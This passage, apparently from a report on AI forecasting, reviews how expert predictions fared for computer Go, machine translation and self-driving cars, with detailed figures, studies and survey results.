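| Bowling | 2015 | 2020 at the latest | none |

When DeepMind announced its program, Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had predicted at least another ten years, and many newspapers repeated the figure. Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about Go. The figure matches Coulom's guess, which was then twenty months old. Still, the result did surprise experts. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, Conn (2016) reported that Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told the Future of Life Institute that AI researchers had not expected it so soon. David Fotland, who had written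 a successful Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

### Why Go was hard, and what random games changed

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Neither step works well in Go. In July 2014, Jonathan Schaeffer and two colleagues, who had built a strong Go program at the University of Alberta, explained why in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* A chess player has about 40 moves to choose from and a Go player can have more than 250, so looking four moves ahead means checking about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

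Scoring the positions is harder still. In chess, adding up the value of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unclear for a hundred moves. Programmers had no rule to copy from strong players, who, Levy noted, often could not explain why one position was better than another beyond saying that the stones had better "shape".

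Around 2005, researchers began to avoid the scoring problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. Coulom published an early version in 2006. From the current position, the program picks a candidate move and plays the rest of the game at random for both sides until one wins. It records only the result, then repeats this many thousands of times. If 73% of the random games after one move end in a win and only 54% after another, the first move is probably better. The program spends most of its time on moves that have done well so far, and some on moves it has hardly tried. In its simplest form, it requires no knowledge of Go except the rules.

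Programs improved quickly. Their results against professionals depend on the handicap, the number of extra stones the weaker player puts on the board before the game begins. The encyclopedia article *Computer Go* lists a win by MogoTW in 2010 with seven stones, wins by Zen in 2012 with five and then four, and a win by Coulom's Crazy Stone in 2013 with four. The American Go E-Journal reported that in March 2014 Crazy Stone beat the professional Norimoto Yoda by two and a half points, again with four stones.

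For decades, programs had gained about one stone a year. On that trend, a program that needed a four-stone handicap in 2012 would need none by 2016, give or take a year or two. But by 2014 the handicap had not fallen for two years. Coulom's forecast of ten years implied a gain of 0.4 stones a year, slower than the old trend but faster than the previous two years. It was a reasonable guess for someone who expected progress to continue as before.

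In 2004 Schaeffer thought that no computer would beat the best players in his lifetime, but by July 2014 he already found it plausible that one would do so soon. His revision was larger than most that followed AlphaGo, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed it.

### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers.

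The first, the policy network, estimates how likely each possible next move is in a given position. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then played thousands of games against other versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favour the moves that led to wins. After this training, it could beat the best existing Go programs without looking ahead.

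DeepMind trained the second network, the value network, on games that the policy network had played against itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, which is the judgement that programmers had failed to write down as rules.

During a game, AlphaGo still simulates possible continuations. The policy network narrows the search to a few promising moves at each turn. The value network evaluates the positions that the search reaches, so the search can also be shallower. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in chess.

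DeepMind first tested AlphaGo on a single machine against other leading programs, and it won all but one of 500 games. Between 5 and 9 October 2015, in private in London, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, when Nature published the technical paper. For more than three months after the match, nearly everyone outside the company was still forecasting when a program would first beat a professional on equal terms.

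After the announcement, experts disagreed about the next match. Fotland and Schaeffer both expected Lee Sedol to win. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought Lee was considerably stronger than Fan Hui, but would not predict that humans would stay ahead much longer. The day before the match, Brundage extrapolated from DeepMind's figures on how AlphaGo's strength rose with computing power to estimate its strength at the match's thinking time. That alone put the program at roughly Lee's level, so he gave it a very good chance of winning. He acknowledged that his estimate assumed steady returns from extra computing, which nobody had shown. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March and the match by four games to one.

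### The warnings of December 2014

A 2012 book on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), quoted in a blog post by den Hengst, had already explained that such methods did badly at Go because a value function, a formula that scores positions, was too hard to learn accurately. It called for new ways to learn a value function that would still be fast to compute.

In December 2014, two groups independently published neural networks that had learned much of the Go knowledge that programmers could not write down. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a network at the University of Edinburgh to predict the moves of expert players. It predicted 44% of moves correctly on one collection of games, compared with 41% for the best earlier method they knew of. Earlier move predictors had played poorly on their own, but this one consistently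 beat GNU Go, a well-known program of the older kind.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a network that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. One of the team, a strong amateur, scored about 52% on a sample of the same positions. Without any search, the network won 97% of its games against GNU Go and 47% against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that examined about two million positions per move. It won only 11% when Pachi was given ten times as many simulations, so a sceptic could fairly say it was still well behind the best programs.

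Two other results in the same paper were more informative. Larger networks played much better. The three-layer version won 3% of its games against GNU Go and the twelve-layer version won 97%, and the team saw signs that further growth would help. With Monte Carlo search added, the program beat the network alone in 87% of games. Maddison and colleagues concluded that both parts would improve with more computing power and lead to considerably stronger programs, but they gave no date. All four later co-wrote the Nature paper on AlphaGo, whose policy network predicted expert moves with 57% accuracy, only two points better than the figure they had published a year earlier.

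Another team soon confirmed the method with darkforest, a Facebook program described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015). Its network alone reached 3 dan, a solid amateur rank, on a public Go server. With search added, it reached 5 dan, level with Zen and Crazy Stone. By January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using its own neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan.

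Few people used this evidence to forecast a date. Bowling gave his five-year limit soon after the December papers, though nobody recorded whether they were his reason. Yamashita's forecast succeeded by following the trend line, since he made it three years before the papers. Brundage reports that people at a gathering of game-AI experts about a year before AlphaGo's announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Coulom made his guess seven months before the papers appeared, so he could not have taken them into account. Even a forecaster who took them seriously could have kept the same median, as the engineer did after her first two findings.

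### How far above the trend

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's advance was less sudden than it looked, because AlphaGo differed from earlier programs in computing power and staff as well as in method. He used Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo was rated about 2200 when it ran on 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, the type of chip best suited to neural networks. That was only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. With 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, it was rated well over 3000. Hardware alone produced this gap of more than 800 points, and at 800 points the weaker side wins about one game in a hundred.

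A graph of past results does not show how much the programs' resources differed. According to a caveat on computer-go.info, which plots games between humans and programs, the programs in one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on darkforest. Brundage was less sure about data, since he had not compared AlphaGo's training games with those used for other programs. He concluded that AlphaGo might have arrived a few years ahead of the trend in reported strength, and that forecasters should have expected some improvement on that trend once a large company took an interest.

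Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advances in AI to come suddenly, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained little new technology, "yet it broke trends on Go performance". He says precursors existed but did not form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his related objection that progress can look gradual afterwards, once people know which measure to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time.

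That objection partly applies to Brundage, who published his analysis after the result, although he says that he and others had disputed Coulom's pessimism on Twitter beforehand. Yamashita published his forecast in advance, but he was only one forecaster, and Brundage concedes that the later slowdown would probably have led Yamashita to push his date back. Hardware does not explain everything either. Facebook's program ran on up to 64 GPUs but only matched Crazy Stone. The single-machine AlphaGo that won 499 games out of 500 used eight GPUs, though far more ordinary processors. Self-play and the value network, which DeepMind added after 2014, probably account for much of that difference.

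The claim that AlphaGo broke the trend by a decade is much weaker, because it compares the program with Coulom's guess rather than with a trend. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the climb from beginner to superhuman play at more than thirty years, from before 1987 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Arriving ten years early would have meant skipping about a third of that climb. The handicap record points to a much smaller jump, since the old rate of one stone a year would have eliminated the handicap by about 2016, and the stall after 2012 would have delayed that by a few years.

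If AlphaGo came two or three years early, then DeepMind's work explains two or three of the eight years by which Coulom missed. He missed by the other five or six because his forecast allowed for neither a new method nor a bigger effort. This split is rough, partly because the method and the effort went together. Crazy Stone used no GPUs, and neural networks made hundreds of them worth buying. But with the new method and without the big effort, Facebook's small team had only reached the level of programs that needed four stones against a professional.

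Levy gave much the same explanation. He wrote in February 2016 that he had judged the difficulty of Go correctly but had not foreseen that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would decide to take it on. The game-AI experts who discussed a concerted effort by Google had allowed for this by making their forecast conditional on such an effort, but nobody asked them for a date.

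## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966 and 2014 to 2017

Machine translation has had two reversals, half a century apart. In the early 1960s, researchers and their sponsors lost faith in a goal that its promoters had said was three to five years away. Between 2015 and 2017, nearly the whole field switched from the method it had used for a decade to neural networks.

### Sixty sentences in New York

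On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University gave the first public demonstration of machine translation, in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions within seconds. The sentences dealt with politics, law, chemistry and military affairs, among other subjects, according to IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954). The Paris Review's *Amazing Robot Brain Translates Russian* (2015) puts the number of sentences at more than sixty.

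The Georgetown-IBM program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). One rule reversed two words, so that the Russian phrase that is literally "general major" came out as "major general". The linguists had picked the sentences in advance to suit the vocabulary and the rules. The demonstration would therefore have gone about equally well whether general translation was five years away or fifty (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it should hardly have changed anyone's forecast.

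Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. But he also predicted that in five years, perhaps three, computers would be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. Plumb (1954) reported narrower forecasts in the New York Times. IBM expected to have a machine designed for translation within three to five years, and the Georgetown scholars thought they could finish the "literary" side of the system by then. Hutchins writes that the demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future, but by this report's definitions it was a false alarm.

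### The box in the pen

In the early 1950s, before the demonstration, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future and that researchers should aim at something easier. He again called the goal unreasonable in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), a survey of American and British work for the US Office of Naval Research.

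Bar-Hillel's best-known argument came a year later in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He told a short story about a boy called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." An English reader sees at once that this pen is a playpen, although the word usually means something to write with. Readers can tell because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Grammar doesn't settle the meaning, and neither do the neighbouring words, since boxes and children can also appear in a text about writing pens.

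A computer would need facts like these about every object a text might mention, and people can work out new ones without limit. Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a computer a universal encyclopedia was too fanciful to deserve discussion.

The example shows that a program with no knowledge of the world will make some mistakes. It does not show how many, or whether a program could acquire that knowledge without someone entering it by hand. Bar-Hillel was less pessimistic than his title suggests. In the same survey, he expected that machines would do part of the work of commercial translation in the near future, with people's help.

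He had made no new measurement, and his own opinion had hardly changed since the early 1950s, but Dostert's five years had passed without a useful system, which was strong evidence against the forecast. Suppose a sponsor in 1954 had been 80% sure that Dostert was right, and had expected a 90% chance of a useful system by the end of 1959 if he was right and no chance if he was wrong. The absence of a system in 1960 is then ten times as probable if Dostert was wrong, so the missed deadline alone lowers the sponsor's odds from 4 to 1 in his favour to 4 to 10, a probability of 29%.

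### What ALPAC changed

Opinion shifted over the next few years. Bar-Hillel (1962) described those who shared his view as "a small but apparently growing minority". Anthony Oettinger (1963), who had written his Harvard doctoral thesis on automatic dictionaries in 1954, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique and blamed the original hopes on overzealous promoters and wishful users.

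In April 1964, at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found no shortage of human translators in the US government. Machine output needed so much human correction that it saved neither time nor money, and the committee saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

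Hutchins (1996) points out that some of the report's twenty appendices had as much impact as its 34 pages of main text. He singles out an evaluation by the psychologist John Carroll, in which readers rated human translations as more intelligible and more faithful to the original than machine translations.

The committee recommended that the government fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without expecting practical translation from it soon. It also recommended spending on improvements to translation itself, including ways to speed up human translators and to judge the quality and cost of their work. The committee wanted to change the purpose of the money, and a reader could take its advice as an argument for more research. But sponsors mostly acted on its pessimism about machine translation, and research on machine translation in the United States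 nearly stopped for a decade.

Participants disagreed about whether the report caused this. Winfred Lehmann, who had led a translation project at the University of Texas and had a stake in the matter, blames the committee in *Machine Translation Resurrected*. He says it was headed by a non-linguist and abruptly ended the funding. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic for four or five years and had already cut their spending. That would date the change to 1962 or 1963, and government support for Georgetown's project did end in 1963.

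Nelson's account fits the sequence better. Agencies seldom ask an academy whether to continue a programme they are happy with, so the 1964 request was a sign of doubt, and by then a future committee member had sided with Bar-Hillel in print. ALPAC mostly recorded a change that experts and sponsors had been making since about 1960. But the report turned scattered doubts into an official finding that every agency knew the others had read, and groups that had kept their grants until 1966, such as Lehmann's, could well have experienced it as a sudden cut. Many researchers in the field lost their funding but never accepted the verdict.

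The rise and fall in expectations resemble the first half of the hype cycle, but the second half took decades to arrive, longer than most companies would have waited.

### From phrases to networks

In the early 2010s the leading method was phrase-based statistical translation. It relied on millions of sentences that people had translated, such as the proceedings of bilingual parliaments. A program worked out which words corresponded in each pair of sentences, then collected short matching phrases and counted how often each translation occurred. For example, the French "maison" might be translated as "house" 60% of the time and "home" 30% of the time, and "maison bleue" usually as "blue house".

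To translate a new sentence, the program cuts it into phrases, looks up the candidates for each, and tries many combinations and orders. It scores each result on how common the phrase translations are and how natural the English sounds. The naturalness score comes from a second set of counts, which record the English words that tend to follow one another. These counts cover only about five words at a time, so the program can easily give a plural subject a singular verb when the two are ten words apart.

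A neural system replaces the separate tables with a single network. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes one such design. An encoder processes the source sentence word by word and compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers. A decoder uses that list to compute, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that it is the first word of the translation. The decoder picks a likely word, then repeats the calculation for the next one, taking into account the words it has already produced.

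Squeezing a long sentence into the same few numbers as a short one loses information. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio addressed this the same year in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before producing each word, the decoder gives every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the lists. For the second English word of "la maison bleue", the weights might be 0.05 on "la", 0.10 on "maison" and 0.85 on "bleue", which makes "blue" the likely choice. Researchers call this mechanism attention. The network learns how to set the weights from the translated sentences as it learns to translate.

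There were strong early signs of the change by the end of 2014. On a standard English-to-French test, a system built by Sutskever and his colleagues scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translation. The phrase-based system they compared it with scored 33.3. However, most researchers had spent years on phrase-based software, and a lead of 1.5 points on one language pair gave them little reason to abandon it.

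### What researchers adopted

The field had an unusually good way to settle the question. Since 2006, WMT, a workshop that became a conference, has held an annual contest in which teams translate the same new texts and people judge the results. Philipp Koehn, a pioneer of the phrase-based method, described the change in his 2017 textbook chapter *Neural Machine Translation*. In 2015, only one entry was purely neural, and it was competitive but trailed the established systems. In 2016, neural systems won for almost every language pair, and in 2017 almost every entry was neural.

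Most of the victories of 2016 went to a group at the University of Edinburgh. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch reported in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* that, among systems using only the supplied data, judges had ranked theirs first or joint first in seven of the eight translation directions they entered. They had improved on the 2014 design mainly by splitting rare words into smaller pieces and by machine-translating ordinary text in the target language back into the source language to make extra training data.

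A second comparison shows how far neural systems broke with the trend. In their 2017 tutorial *Practical Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Haddow scored several years of Edinburgh's English-to-German systems on one fixed test. The best score among the older kind of system rose from 20.3 BLEU points in 2013 to 22.1 in 2016, or 0.6 a year. The 2016 neural system scored 24.7, and its 2017 successor scored 26.0. At the older systems' rate of improvement, reaching 24.7 would have taken about four more years.

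Google announced its own system in September 2016, a few weeks after the contest results. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 88% |
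| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 59% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google described the new system as cutting translation errors by about 60%, but the figure is the reduction in the gap between raters' scores for the old system and for human translations, not a count of errors. The test sentences were also short, well formed and taken out of context. Even so, Google was confident enough to switch its public Chinese-to-English service to the new system at once, and by November it had switched eight language pairs. Facebook finished its move to neural translation in August 2017.

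Few translation researchers had published forecast dates, so there is no series of them to compare with these events. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers were asked when machines would translate as well as a fluent amateur, and their median answer was 2024. Nobody had asked a comparable group that question in 2013, so it is impossible to say whether the expected date had changed.

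The methods that teams adopted are a better record of this reversal. Teams probably did not switch through copying alone, which the theory of cascades predicts can spread a method. Every team could train a neural system on the same public data and see its score before deciding, and the judges did not know which system had produced which translation. The 2014 papers had persuaded a few groups to try neural systems, and the rest followed within a year of the 2016 results. Google's announcement came too late to have prompted the switch.

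### Sceptics, and a claim of parity

Koehn was among the people best placed to find fault with the neural systems. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and phrase-based English-to-Spanish systems on increasing amounts of text. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU points and the phrase-based system scored 16.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 24 million words, and with the full collection of nearly 400 million words it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4.

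The neural system's mistakes were also harder to spot. When it lacked data, it produced smooth Spanish unrelated to the original, whereas a phrase-based system left words untranslated or produced broken sentences. The neural system did worse than the phrase-based one on subjects missing from its training text and on sentences of more than about sixty words.

These results were consistent with the contest, where teams had plenty of data on the right subject, but they cast doubt on whether neural systems would also win in most of the world's languages, which have little translated text. The neural systems' weakness with little data came partly from their settings. In 2019 Sennrich and Zhang showed that a carefully tuned neural system could beat the phrase-based method with far less data than Koehn and Knowles had needed.

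In March 2018 a Microsoft team made a much stronger claim in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018). They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations. By that definition, their system matched professional translators on news sentences from the 2017 contest.

Two groups soon re-examined the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the two versions. The translators had no clear preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. A machine that translates each sentence separately can use two names for the same person, and raters who see only separate sentences won't notice. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that about half of the Chinese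 sentences had themselves been translated from English, which made them simpler. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translators were still ahead. The Microsoft result held for its own definition and test, but both favoured the machine.

### How near to solved

The contest organisers have since closed both loopholes. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that used only texts written in the source language, gave judges whole documents, and selected hard passages. Professional translators marked the errors and, for most language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100.

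Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations reached it in 6 of the 15 pairs that had them, and the best machine was significantly ahead in the other nine. The human lead was largest for English into Icelandic, at 87.5 against 77.6. Machines led by 83.4 to 70.5 for English into Russian. For English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8 and the human 9.6, and many systems produced Swahili instead. Because the human score was so low and the judges rarely agreed, these scores are weak evidence of how well either translated.

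This is still weaker than beating the best a human can do. Tom Kocmi, the lead organiser, explained on SlatorPod's *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie* that the human translators faced fatigue and time pressure and were not allowed to start from a machine draft. Marking errors also doesn't reward good style, which may be why literary texts got the highest scores.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the translation contests in which experts had marked each error. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. The median researcher in the 2016 survey had expected machines to match a fluent amateur in 2024, so the forecast was, if anything, too late.

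The same three researchers entered an automatic judge in the 2026 contest, held in Budapest in late October. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes the judge, which ranked human translations edited from machine drafts at the top and those written from scratch in the middle of the field. An automatic judge may simply give higher scores to wording that stays close to the original, as machine drafts do. In 2025, the system that led nearly every automatic ranking dropped several places when people judged it.

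Researchers have since changed methods again, with much less fuss. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) write in *North Small Translate* that the field has almost entirely moved to large language models. An early version of their model, built at Cohere, translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, which left them short of difficult material to train on.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading systems still mistranslate, each with rules for what a correct translation must contain. Contributors kept only the failures, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often systems fail on ordinary text. One input is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses, while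 a human translator rendered them as men. As in the box-in-the-pen example, the correct translation depends on a fact that the writer did not need to state.

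## Self-driving cars, 2004 to 2026

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made an argument about driving that resembles Bar-Hillel's about translation. They held that computers can do work that people can reduce to rules, and gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of work that people can't. The driver has to judge the speed of the approaching cars, notice the cyclist beside them and guess whether a man at the kerb is about to step out. They could hardly imagine anyone finding rules for all that. They had taken the same view a year earlier in a paper with David Autor, which the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind later cited as a case of economists underestimating machines.

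### Two races and an announcement

The evidence available in 2004 supported their view. On 13 March that year DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with a million-dollar prize for the fastest. None of the fifteen finalists finished. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

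DARPA repeated the race on 8 October 2005 over 132 miles, for a prize of $2 million. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than the best vehicle of the year before.

Levy and Murnane could still have objected that a desert has no oncoming traffic. DARPA's third contest, in November 2007, partly answered that objection. Eleven vehicles had to drive about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base, alongside each other and human-driven cars, and six finished. Edwin Olson, who was on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team, recalled in Tech Brew's *Our self-driving future has yet to materialize. What’s next for AV tech?* that the hardware was terrible, the steering imprecise and the ride bad, but that the car got there.

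Google hired several of the leading competitors and started its own project in 2009. On 9 October 2010 it announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on Californian roads, with a trained person at the wheel who only occasionally took control. *Race Against the Machine* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2011) compares this announcement with Levy and Murnane's book to illustrate how much technology had surprised people.

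People who had followed the races had less reason to be surprised, since they had seen three public tests in under four years, each of which was harder than the last or produced better results. The announcement also contradicted the book less than it seemed to. Google had shown that a car could handle most traffic while a person stood by for the rest, and nobody yet knew how long it would take to automate the rest. The size of this first reversal can't be measured, because Levy and Murnane gave no year.

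### Promises with dates

After 2010 the people building the cars did give years.

| When | Who | What they said would happen | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | It will sell affordable self-driving cars | 2020 |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His son, then 11, will not need a driving licence in four and a half years | 2019 |
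| August 2016 | Ford | It will build robotaxis (driverless taxis) in high volume, without steering wheels | 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| November 2017 | General Motors (GM) | It will run robotaxis in dense cities | 2019 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, the renamed Google project | It will have up to 20,000 Jaguars for driverless rides | about 2022 |

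All seven dates passed without the promised result, though Google's project came closest. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund. That was three years after Brin's date, and the service was open only to people in part of the metropolitan area.

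Most of these forecasters had better data than outsiders, but they also had reasons to sound confident. Brin spoke as California's governor signed a law allowing testing, and GM was presenting its plans to investors. As van Lente described, forecasts like these are partly attempts to win permission and money. Urmson was more candid with a technology audience in Austin in March 2016, a year after the remark about his son. He said that newspaper estimates ranged from three years to thirty, and that both were right because the cars would arrive in easy places long before difficult ones.

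### The retreat after March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each switch. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The backup driver was watching a video on her phone.

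Uber's cars had driven between two and three million test miles by the time of the fatal crash. A car as safe as the average human driver would have had a 2 or 3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance, so the death was strong evidence that Uber's cars were less safe than human drivers. It was much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, and those companies did not immediately change their launch dates. Waymo announced its plan for 20,000 Jaguars nine days after the crash, and GM kept promising a 2019 launch.

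Executives began retracting their forecasts in November 2018, when Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that self-driving cars would take decades to become common and would always have some limits. In April 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, told an audience in Detroit, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." He kept Ford's 2021 launch date but expected the first cars to have narrow uses in mapped areas. In July 2019 GM's subsidiary Cruise gave up its plan to launch that year. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted in July 2021 that he had not expected the problem to be so hard, but he continued to announce new dates.

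Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded to build their robotaxi system, shut down in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable self-driving cars were a long way off.

Cruise lasted two years longer. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024. Tech Brew reports that GM blamed the time and money that expansion would take and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". The second reason is hard to reconcile with the view that the technology doesn't work.

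### The long tail

Engineers had underestimated what they call the long tail, the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose 10,000 kinds of odd event can confuse a car, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. The car then gets confused once every 10,000 miles. A company that drives a million test miles will encounter about a hundred of these events. If it teaches the car to handle all of them, the other 9,900 remain, and the car still gets confused once every 10,100 miles.

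Engineers solve common problems early, such as stop signs, which a car meets thousands of times in its first months. Anyone who extrapolates from that period will expect to finish soon. There had already been a warning against such forecasts. In 1995 two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a van that steered itself for 98% of about 2,850 miles while they worked the pedals. Driverless service opened to the public 25 years later, in one favourable place.

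The Cruise accident is a good example of the long tail of rare events, because few engineers would have thought to test for another car throwing a person under the front bumper. People often cite Herzberg's death as an example too, but it is a poor one because pedestrians cross roads in the wrong place every day.

Rare events also make safety hard to prove. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars are exactly that dangerous, the chance that they drive *n* million miles without a death is e^(−0.0109*n*), which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 275. A company that wants to be 95% confident that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers therefore needs 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes this figure from a 2016 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A hundred cars driving day and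 night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles to demonstrate their safety, so test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale. At the time, no developer had logged much more than 1.3 million miles. Anyone who did this calculation in 2016 could have seen that no company would have statistical proof of a low death rate by 2021. Companies could still launch, however, because regulators did not require such proof, and Waymo launched without it.

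The long tail of rare cases also affects how engineers build the software. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that it is unrealistic to cover every rare case with hand-written rules, and that he expects systems that learn to drive from data to cover many more of them. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down the rules, but the mistake, as in Go, was to assume that a machine would need them.

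### What the industry told McKinsey

In three surveys, the consulting firm McKinsey has asked industry leaders when they expect cars to reach different levels on a standard scale of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch constantly. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car drives without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a mapped city. Robotaxis are Level 4.

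McKinsey surveyed 75 executives in 2021 for *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, drawing them from car, transport and software companies working on self-driving cars. It repeated the survey in the summer of 2023 for *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and again for *Where to next?*. The trade publication MOVEMNT dates the last survey to January 2025 and reports that it covered 91 decision-makers, 43 of them European.

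| Use | 2021 survey | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028 to 2031 | 2032 |
| Private cars that drive themselves in cities | not stated | 2030 | 2032 |

Robotaxis have two entries for 2023 because McKinsey reported the 2023 survey's date differently in two articles. Its 2023 article gave "by 2030", while its 2025 article gave the earlier answer as 2029. Depending on which is used, the expected date slipped by a year or not at all between the two surveys. McKinsey's averages across all uses show dates slipping two to three years between the first and second surveys and one to two years between the second and third.

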